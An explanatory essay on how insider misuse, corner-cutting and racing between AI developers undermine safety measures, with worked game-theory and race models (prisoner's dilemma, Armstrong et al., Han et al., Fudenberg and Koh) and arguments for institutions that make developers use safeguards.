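# How defection, corner-cutting and racing between developers undermine AI safety measures

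## Why a safety measure depends on the people who control it

An AI safety measure, or safeguard, is any test, monitor, restriction or procedure meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as training that makes it refuse requests for help with weapons. Others are outside it, such as a second program that screens conversations, a limit on which employees may copy the model's files, or tests before release. A few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, control most of the safeguards for the most powerful systems. These companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

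AI safety researchers mostly study whether safety measures work. But a measure that works may still go unused, so some people conclude that technical safety work is insufficient without institutions that make people use the results. These institutions include laws, regulators, agreements between companies, outside audits, and internal rules that a manager cannot waive alone. The idea is older than the present AI industry. System safety engineers have studied accidents in software-controlled systems for decades, and *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a handbook chapter that applies their lessons to AI, has as its core assumption that design choices in the model or algorithm cannot make a system safe by themselves. On this view, safety engineers also have to design the institutions around the system.

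### Four decisions between a safeguard and protection

A developer might have a program that reads requests to a chatbot and blocks those that seek help with making a pathogen more dangerous. Even if it works well in the laboratory, somebody has to decide to build it into the product, which takes engineers away from other work. Somebody has to run it everywhere, including on free accounts, the traffic of large business customers, the company's own staff and the older model still on sale. Somebody then has to act on what it finds. Similarly, a test result that shows a new model guiding a novice through a dangerous procedure prevents nothing until a manager reads it and postpones the release. For as long as the product is in use, the company also has to keep deciding whether to retain the program if it slows every answer, annoys legitimate biologists or loses the company a contract.

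If each of these decisions is right 95% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, all four are right only 81% of the time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters in other technologies, likewise argues that how far a technical practice reduces real harm depends on how it is governed, and that a voluntary security audit does little good if the company's leaders don't act on the result.

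Technical researchers make a similar point about their own field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of frontier developers and government safety institutes. Its executive summary states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods alone are "not enough without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". For sexual abuse imagery, for instance, the contributors consider the science comparatively mature, but protection is limited by insufficient standardisation and adoption, and by safeguards that users can remove too easily. These conclusions are the contributors' shared judgement rather than a measurement, so they don't establish what share of incidents was preventable. They still carry some weight because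 the agenda excludes policy research and aims to attract funding for technical work.

### How much coverage matters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard stops 99% of harmful outcomes wherever people apply it, and that they apply it to 90% of use. Of 1,000 harmful outcomes that would otherwise occur, 900 fall within the covered use, and the safeguard stops 891 of them. The other 9 still occur, as do all 100 in the uncovered use, for a total of 109, or 10.9%.

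| Invented case | Stopped where applied | Share of use covered | Harmful outcomes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 99% | 90% | 10.9% |
| Better safeguard | 99.9% | 90% | 10.1% |
| Wider coverage | 99% | 99% | 2.0% |

If a research team makes the safeguard miss ten times less often, that is a large technical improvement, but the share of harm that gets through falls by less than one percentage point. A manager who extends the old safeguard to 99% of use cuts that share by more than four fifths. In general, if *e* is the share of harm stopped where the safeguard applies and *c* is the share of use covered, the share that gets through is 1 − *ce*. Even a perfect safeguard cannot bring it below 1 − *c*, the share of use left uncovered.

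Whether better management or better research prevents more harm depends on the starting point. If a safeguard stops only half of the harm where it is applied, 55% gets through at 90% coverage. Raising coverage to 99% lowers that only to 50.5%, whereas raising the safeguard's effectiveness to 90% instead lowers it to 19%. For some dangers, a safeguard this weak is probably the more realistic starting point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also warns that developers are distributing models with advanced biological and chemical abilities behind safeguards that people can consistently get round, and that the science of trustworthy AI does not yet adequately cover some severe risks.

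Harmful attempts may also be concentrated in the uncovered tenth of use, because people who intend harm look for access without the safeguard. If 40% of harmful attempts went through that tenth, the original safeguard would let through 40.6% of all harmful attempts, instead of the 10.9% calculated by assuming that attempts are spread evenly over all use.

### Insider misuse, corner-cutting and racing

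Coverage falls short for different reasons, and three of them need separating because they call for different remedies.

An insider is a person with authorised access to a developer's models, code or decisions, from a contractor to the chief executive. Insider misuse is using that access for something the safeguards exist to prevent. For example, an engineer might switch off the screening on a private copy of a model and have it write hacking software to sell. The motive is personal, such as money, power, a grudge or a cause, and one person or a small group makes the decision, usually in secret. Misuse is hardest to deal with when the insider is a senior leader, because the person breaking the rule is then the one who would normally enforce it.

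Corner-cutting is shortening, weakening or skipping a safety measure to save time or money, with no intent to cause harm. For example, a project leader has scheduled ten days of tests, and the company has already announced a launch date. After four days nothing alarming has turned up, and the leader approves the release without finishing the tests. A budget and a deadline are enough for this to happen, even without a competitor. The decision often lies with middle managers who sincerely consider themselves careful.

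Racing means developing AI faster than one would if one could rely on rivals to slow down too. For example, the boards of two companies might each want six months of testing, but settle for six weeks after learning that the other plans a spring release. Each company's leaders make this decision based on what they expect their rival to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that developing very advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, and that fear of a rival's decisive lead could push otherwise responsible actors into cutting corners. The paper adds that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

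Corner-cutting and racing can look identical from outside, because in both a company tests for less time than it planned. They differ in whether the people in charge would have done the same without a rival. This difference matters in practice because a company can restrain its own insiders and hurried managers if it has the will, through access controls or a safety team that is independent of the launch schedule. It cannot stop a race by itself, because its own restraint does not change its rival's plans.

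Defection, a term from game theory, can overlap with any of these categories. It means knowingly breaking a rule, promise or agreement that others rely on. The engineer with the private copy defects, but a racing company defects only if it has promised to go slower. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) use the word more broadly, for any company that fails to maintain an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and they acknowledge that a company may defect in this sense without intending to.

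### What safety costs, and who pays

Even people who want a safe system may leave a safeguard off, because most safeguards take extra time or money or reduce performance. These burdens, measured against an unsafe system, are called the safety tax or alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, notes that the word "tax" can mislead, because it includes developers' time and computing power as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to a total loss of performance, where the only choice is between an unsafe system and none.

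Real cases lie in between, though it is hard to say where. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) cites experiments in which training on human feedback lowered models' scores on reasoning tests and a light form of safety retraining reduced performance by a small but measurable amount. The losses varied from task to task. Young also notes that the concept had lacked a mathematical definition, so there is no agreed figure for the size of the tax. Askell and colleagues list drawbacks that no benchmark would capture. Companies have to pay for testing and for research into social effects. A speed limit that makes a self-driving car safer also makes it slower, and a firm that refuses to build a certain kind of facial recognition forgoes the revenue. The largest drawback may be lost time, if being first to market is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues add that late entrants can learn from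 the leader's research and mistakes, and that where this advantage is larger, the pressure to skimp on safety is weaker.

EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises a distinction that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes between two approaches to the tax. One is to get the tax paid, by persuading individual actors or helping groups coordinate so that all of them pay. The other is to reduce it through better methods. Most technical safety research takes the second approach, and the claim about institutions is that this approach is not enough without the first.

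A lower alignment tax, meaning that developers give up less to align a system, may not always improve safety. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, AI researcher David Krueger argues that people have little incentive to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what its makers want and so is of little use. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it grows. Krueger gives the example of a system that earns its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, but the owner's accounts include only the billion dollars. Economists call such harm to people outside a transaction an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that private actors have less incentive to invest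 in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Competition makes the tax harder to bear. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to complete or skip the safety tests on a new model. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff first and B's second. Higher payoffs are better, and the numbers are again invented.

| | B tests | B skips |
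|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping, because skipping gets A to market first. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Skipping is better for A whatever B does, and the table is symmetrical, so the same holds for B. Both skip and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had tested.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Its name comes from a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, even though both would do better if both kept silent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. "Both skip" is an equilibrium here, because if only one developer switches to testing, it drops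 from 2 to 1. "Both test" is not, because either developer can move from 3 to 4 by skipping.

If the two companies promise each other to test, the promise doesn't change the payoffs. It doesn't help even if A trusts B completely, as a comparison by Askell and colleagues shows. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will test. Testing is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A, and skipping is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Skipping is worth exactly 1 more for every value of *p*. A large enough fine for skipping would change A's decision because it changes the payoffs. If a regulator always collects the fine, any amount above 1 makes testing the better choice whether or not B tests. If inspectors catch only half of those who skip, the fine has to exceed 2.

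Whether the real payoffs look like this is disputed. Suppose that skipping the tests raises the risk of an accident that would also hurt A, so that A gets 2.5 instead of 4 for skipping alone. A then does best to test if its rival tests and to skip if its rival skips. This game, called a stag hunt, has two equilibria, one where both test and one where both skip. A promise to test is worth something if the other side believes it, because A does better by testing once *p* exceeds two thirds. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on LessWrong, argues that the AI race takes this form once the risk of disaster is high enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar view of competition between states, which it calls a trust dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon,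 2025) allows for both games. In its model of two countries, the prisoner's dilemma holds as long as the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared loss from a riskier system.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt affects which institutions would help. In a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to punish defection, while in a stag hunt it may be enough that each side can verify what the other is doing. In either game, a developer that expects its rival to skip a safety measure will skip it too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". His reasoning fits both games.

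A single round between two players is a crude model. Askell and colleagues point out that real companies interact repeatedly, so each has something to lose by cheating early, and one-shot games probably make the outlook seem worse than it is. They also ask why drug companies, which profit greatly from speed, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces have made unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them.

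### The claim as an argument

The case for institutions can now take the form of three premises and a conclusion.

1. A safety measure protects people only if those in control of the AI system use it.
2. Those in control have reasons, and the opportunity, not to use it.
3. Better safety technology does not remove those reasons.
4. So protection also needs institutions that change the reasons or take away the opportunity.

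Hardly anyone would deny the first premise, but how often safeguards go unused is an open question. Case reports can show that developers sometimes shorten or omit safeguards, but not how often, because companies seldom publish the cases where nothing went wrong, or where something did and nobody noticed.

More kinds of evidence bear on the second premise: mathematical models of races, experiments in which people or language models play such games, records from other competitive industries, cases of insider misuse, and testimony from staff. There are also serious arguments against it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells other firms access to a language model. Those firms lose money when the model misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally raises the provider's investment in safety. *How Could AI Eliminate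 Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, also argues that competition does not always reduce safety, and lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome. These are good reasons to expect providers to take care over failures that customers notice and that cost them money. They are much weaker when the failures harm people outside the sale, because the price of access then does not reflect the harm.

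The third premise is the most open to challenge. A safeguard that took no extra time or money and did not reduce performance would remove the usual motives for corner-cutting and much of the pressure from racing, so measurements of the safety tax are direct evidence for or against the premise. But a low safety tax would not remove the motive of an insider, such as an engineer, who wants to misuse a model, and a model that follows its user's intentions more faithfully would also be more useful to that insider.

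Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if institutions can do what it requires, and some have done it badly. The evidence consists of written commitments, attempts at agreement and law, and the record of other industries. Askell and colleagues compare two US self-regulation schemes. Responsible Care, in the chemical industry, has a poorer reputation than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose members inspect one another's plants and share good practice. They suggest the nuclear scheme may work better because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

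## Models in which competition lowers the level of safety

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer either completes its safety tests or skips them. Real developers choose how much testing to do, and they differ in ability, how many rivals they face and how much they mind losing. Economists and game theorists have built models with these features. Most of the inputs are guesses, and nobody can check the models against a finished race to very advanced AI, so the percentages below are not forecasts. The models can still show which conditions make competition dangerous and what would have to change to reduce the danger.

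### A race in which precautions slow a team down

Much of the later work follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

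The larger *µ* is, the more capability matters relative to risk-taking. If *µ* is 10, a team gains one point by dropping every precaution, while capabilities can differ by up to ten points. If *µ* is 0.5, a team with no precautions always beats a fully careful one, whatever their capabilities.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

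Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Every team then faces the same decision, so there should be an equilibrium in which all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find it, suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*.

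Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it, and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost arises only in cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. In those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by *ε*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

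*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ* is at least *en*, where *n* is the number of teams, the teams choose total safety. With two teams, *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. With five teams, each chooses 0.3, and the risk is 70%. A team with four rivals seldom wins, so it seldom bears the extra risk it takes on, but cutting precautions still improves its chances of winning by as much as it would with one rival.

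### Why knowing more can be worse

In the next case, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. The probability that all the others are weaker, and so that it wins, is (*x*/*µ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Each team again balances the gain from a small cut in safety against the loss, which gives *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which chosen safety rises with capability. The solution is a straight line, *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the maximum of 1. For two teams with *e* = 1, this is *s* = *x*/2. The stronger team wins, and with *µ* = 1.5 its average capability is 1, so its average safety is 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

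If everyone's capability is public, only the gap ∆ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to lower its own safety to *s* − ∆, which is also its expected payoff from winning. Its expected payoff from losing is *s*(1 − *e*). It prefers to lose as long as *s* is no higher than ∆/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety up to that level without being overtaken. Against a bitter rival (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster, and one that is only 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk with two teams is about 52%.

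The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster at *µ* = 1.5:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 51.9% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75.0% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 29.6% |

Information raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak can drop its precautions and seldom suffer the consequences, since it will probably lose anyway. Dropping them brings its score closer to the stronger team's, so the stronger team then has to cut its precautions too. In the two-team example with *e* = 1, scores spread over a range of 1.5 when no team knows any team's capability, but only 0.75 when each team knows its own. A given cut in precautions therefore moves a team across twice as large a share of the range. The most capable team possible chooses a safety level of 0.75, the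 level every team chooses without this knowledge, and all the others choose less.

The difference in risk between private and public information is larger when capability matters more. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if every team is weak. With public information, the winner takes risks if the top two teams are close in capability. At *µ* = 4, with two teams and *e* = 1, the risk is 8% with private information and 23% with public information. More teams usually mean more risk, but with private information they can mean less, because a larger group is less likely to consist only of weak teams. At *µ* = 10 and *e* = 0.5, the private-information risk is 0.75% with two teams and 0.04% with five.

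In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, risk can rise when teams know how capable their rivals are. This would count against proposals that developers should disclose their capabilities, but the result is not general. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that in a related model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and a team can nearly guarantee victory by cutting corners. Neither result is an argument against disclosing safeguards. The information that teams receive in Armstrong and colleagues' model is about their rivals' capabilities and does not cover how careful those rivals are.

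### Enmity and the windfall clause

Technology largely determines *µ*, so policy has more influence over enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Another proposal is the windfall clause, under which a developer commits in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* builds on the same race model to study this proposal.

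Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the winner has promised half of it to causes that both teams value as highly as their own money. A winner whose AI succeeds keeps 0.5 and values the gift at another 0.5. The loser also values the gift at 0.5, so losing to a safe rival is half as good as winning, and *e* falls from 1 to 0.5. The table shows that this eliminates the risk for two ignorant teams but leaves a risk of about 30% for teams that know their capabilities.

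The clause works only if the losers care where the money goes. If they don't, it reduces the winner's prize and its potential loss in a disaster by the same proportion, so the equilibrium level of safety does not change. A tax on the winner would therefore have the same effect only if the other teams valued what the tax paid for. The winner would also have to keep its promise when it is richest and hardest to compel.

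### When regulation helps and when it hinders

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that developers calculate an equilibrium. In its evolutionary model, a population of virtual players race in pairs and tend to copy those who do better. A race takes *W* rounds of development. In each round a player is either SAFE, which costs *c*, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and makes development *s* times as fast. (These are new meanings for *s* and *c*.) Players share a small market income *b* in every round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize *B*. A player that is always UNSAFE loses everything with probability *p*. In any round, an inspector may also catch an UNSAFE player, who then earns nothing for that round.

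Some players are always safe and some always unsafe. Others start safe and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

If the race is short, the prize *B* outweighs everything else, and two conditions determine the outcome. The first compares two safe players with two unsafe ones. Two safe players share the prize after *W* rounds, averaging *B*/(2*W*) each per round. Two unsafe players finish *s* times as fast, so each averages *sB*/(2*W*), but has a probability *p* of losing it. Both therefore do better being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, that is, if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

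Safe behaviour may still fail to spread, because an unsafe player facing a safe one takes the whole prize, *sB*/*W* per round, if it avoids disaster, and the safe player gets almost nothing. Safe play has the higher average payoff across one safe and one unsafe opponent only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, *p* must exceed 78%, compared with 33% for the earlier threshold.

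When the risk *p* is between 33% and 78%, players drift into unsafe development although all would do better being safe. At *p* = 60%, for example, each player's average payoff is 0.5 *B*/*W* in an all-safe population and 0.3 *B*/*W* in an all-unsafe one. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in this range. It is redundant above 78%, where players are safe anyway, and harmful below 33%, where it stops them from taking risks that are beneficial on average. As the number of teams grows beyond two, the range in which regulation helps widens until safety does not spread by itself at any level of risk, because one unsafe team is enough to win.

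In long races, the income from each round matters more than the prize, so players have more to lose from being caught or provoking their opponents. Safe behaviour then becomes normal even where the risk is small. Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring in some of these cases, so that players take more risks.

Their recommendations against regulation depend on measuring welfare as the average payoff of the players. They also tried a version in which a disaster hits every racer, and the thresholds for short races stayed the same, but that version still leaves out harm to people outside the race. Suppose each disaster costs outsiders ten times what a safe developer earns. With *s* = 1.5, safe development is then better overall whenever *p* exceeds about 4%, rather than 33%. The developers' incentives have not changed, so the range in which regulation helps now runs from 4% to 78%. The original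 thresholds are reasonable for failures that cost only the developer money, but far too permissive for a catastrophe.

### Unequal developers, more developers and more resources

Inequality between developers could be good for safety if a wide lead lets the leader be careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds some support for this in a model of competing states. A state that is behind waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up, provided that the two rivals are only moderately hostile or its own abilities are limited. If they are highly hostile and the weaker state is fairly capable, this restraint is much less reliable.

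Jensen and colleagues examine whether governments should help the leader, or the most careful developer, to pull ahead. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its chance of avoiding a disaster rises with the computing power it devotes to safety, but falls as its system becomes more capable, at a rate given by *θ*. A high *θ* means a high safety tax. If *θ* is low or negative, there is little or no tax, which might be true of self-driving cars if customers refuse to buy unsafe ones.

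A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes the risk as small as one likes, because nobody else can compete and the subsidised developer can spend its cheap computing power on safety. Smaller subsidies can increase the risk. When *θ* is high, a subsidy does more good (or less harm) if it goes to the more productive developer, but in the example that Jensen and colleagues plot, giving no subsidy is safest when *θ* is very high. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often lowers safety, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically at many settings of the model but did not prove them. The result about large subsidies also assumes that the developer doesn't want a faster system for its own sake.

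*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of developers affects safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work.) In the model, each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of being first. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

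When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In an invented example, four equal firms are racing to build AGI, which has a 40% chance of success, worth 10 to the winner, and a 60% chance of a disaster in which every firm loses 10. A firm that races expects ¼ × 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −5, while one that drops out as the others continue expects −6. All four would get 0 if they all stopped, and a single firm without rivals would not build AGI, because it would expect 4 − 6 = −2. This would explain how an executive can sincerely call for regulating a technology while spending billions on it.

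In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic when the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely when it is above. Jensen and colleagues likewise find that cheaper computing power can either improve or worsen safety, depending in their model on *θ*. If safety and performance each grow with the square root of computing power, and identical developers all use more of it, safety improves when *θ* is below 1 and worsens when it is above 1. Limiting computing power therefore does not improve safety in every market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments or a cautious public project can also help in some conditions.

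Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to deploy too early in order to be first, but can also lead them to wait so that they can free-ride on what a rival learns from its experiments. Deploying too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are more similar.

### Whether cheaper safety removes the temptation

All these models include a trade-off between safety and speed, so they can be used to test the objection that developers would lose most of their reason to skip safeguards if the safeguards barely slowed them down.

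Robert Trager and co-authors built the safety-performance trade-off model to examine what happens when safety gets cheaper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive version, describes a future in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and every company learns of it, yet the systems on the market remain as risky as before. The explanation is risk compensation, in which people take more risks with an activity when it becomes safer. Cyclists who wear helmets may ride a little faster, but they usually keep most of the safety benefit. Companies in a race have a stronger reason to take enough extra risk to cancel the whole benefit, because if they don't, a rival will.

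A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how this can happen. Let *r* be the amount of corner-cutting, from 0 to 1, and let a winner that cuts *r* cause a disaster with probability *kr*. The original model has *k* = 1. A breakthrough lowers *k*, so that a team taking the same shortcuts as before is less likely to cause a disaster. If nobody knows anyone's capability, the same balancing of gain and cost gives a disaster risk of 1 − *kµ*/(*en*), unless the teams run out of precautions to drop. With two teams, *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1:

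| *k* | Corner-cutting *r* | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no breakthrough) | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% |

In this model, halving the danger of each shortcut doubles the total risk, because developers take more shortcuts when each one adds less risk and still advances them just as far. Modeling Cooperation considers such a net increase highly unlikely in practice. It requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance, as this one does, and a particular rule for deciding who wins. Competition can cancel some or all of the safety benefit under less restrictive conditions.

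Risk still falls under some conditions, such as when developers have no restraint left to abandon. Once *r* reaches 1 in the table, any further reduction in *k* lowers the risk in full. Modeling Cooperation describes such companies as operating at a performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively expensive, and notes that safety research may therefore be most useful when companies care least about safety. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, an EA Forum post, suggests that this may be the actual situation, because compensation requires people to be holding back a lot for safety and the commenter doubts that AI developers are. If the commenter is right, safety research does reduce risk, but developers are more reckless than they would be if compensation were a problem.

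Risk also falls if the improvement is large enough, which in this example means that *k* drops below 0.25. It should also fall if customers reward safety so strongly that an unsafe system gains nothing in the market. Finally, risk falls if developers face a limit on corner-cutting that they cannot escape. If a regulator had held *r* at its original 0.25, halving *k* would have reduced the risk from 25% to 12.5%. In an open race the same discovery doubles the risk, so in this model it improves safety because of the regulator.

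Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the two kinds of remedy in a scenario with three developers and a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race. The 75% comes from another group's worked example and is not an estimate. Requiring every developer to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to 25% lowers the chance to 53.6%. A common limit on all developers lowers it to 4.1% by slowing capability research. The gap depends partly on the model's assumption that five times the computing power makes safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast, whereas slower development leaves more time for learning before the most dangerous systems arrive. The gap would be smaller if extra computing power sped up safety learning more.

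### What one-shot models leave out

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Jensen and colleagues, developers choose once, at the same time, so these models share the main weakness of the single-round prisoner's dilemma, which is that rivals cannot respond to each other. When rivals can respond over time, mutual restraint can become possible where it would not be with a single choice. Han and colleagues model a simple form of this response with players who copy their opponent's last move. Human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also tended to repeat their rival's previous choice.

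The models also treat each developer as a single decision-maker that knows how much danger a shortcut adds. In reality, developers disagree about this, and the one that thinks safety is easy will spend the least on it. Jensen and colleagues allow for such disagreement, but their model still assumes that developers know exactly what their rivals believe. None of these models can represent an engineer who removes a safeguard for personal gain, or a manager who ends tests early for reasons unrelated to competition. They can therefore support the claim about institutions only where it concerns racing.

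## Models of when rivals can slow down together

Developers may be able to slow down together if they can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when profit-seeking firms would do so without a government forcing them. They focus on pacing, which is deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up.

In the model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs if none has occurred yet. At a constant hazard of 4% a year,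 the chance of a disaster within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. The hazard may rise as capability gets further ahead of safety, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, racing raises the growth rate of a firm's own profit by α and lowers that of its rival's profit by a smaller amount, β. If both race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of α − β. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

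### When pacing is worth more than racing

Suppose that *r* = 0.10, α = 0.10, β = 0.04 and *g* = 0.5, so that α − β = 0.06. These numbers are invented, and time is in years. The firms start level with each other and at the safety threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year. The hazard λ is the same at any distance above the threshold.

If both firms pace at the threshold speed, there is no hazard and their profits grow at half of 6%, or 3% a year. Discounted at 10%, this income is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03) = 14.3 to each firm. If both race, profits grow at 6%, but the hazard, λ, reduces the value of future income just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is therefore worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06 + λ), or 1/(0.04 + λ). The two values are equal at λ = 0.03, so joint pacing beats joint racing once the hazard exceeds 3% a year. The general formula for this level is (1 − *g*)(α − β).

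Below that hazard level, both firms prefer to race. At a hazard of 2% a year, racing is worth 16.7 to each firm. Either firm can secure at least that much by racing alone, so no promise or threat can sustain permanent pacing. But that hazard means an 18% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so they accept a risk that people outside them might strongly reject. Helping the firms trust each other would not resolve this conflict between the firms and everyone else.

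### Why both firms may race when both would rather pace

At a hazard of 4%, racing is worth 12.5 to each firm and pacing 14.3, but racing can still be an equilibrium. Suppose firm B will race whatever firm A does. If the two are level, A makes nobody safer by slowing down, because B's capability then determines the hazard. If A is ahead, it can keep both firms safe by slowing to the speed of the threshold until B catches up. However, this lowers A's profit growth by (1 − *g*)α, or 5 percentage points a year, and avoids a hazard of only 4%.

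A firm that slows down alone loses 5 points. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets 2 of those points back because the rival takes less business from it, leaving a net loss of 3 points. A hazard between 3% and 5% therefore justifies slowing down together but not alone.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 3% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two levels | 3% to 5% a year | Both racing and pacing |
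| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 5% a year | Only pacing |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as the actual race. If the actual hazard is constant, the effective hazard equals it. If the actual hazard rises as capability pulls ahead, the effective hazard is an average over the whole race that gives later years less weight.

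In the middle region the firms face something like a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. One way to sustain pacing there is for both firms to threaten to race forever if either one stops pacing. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium.

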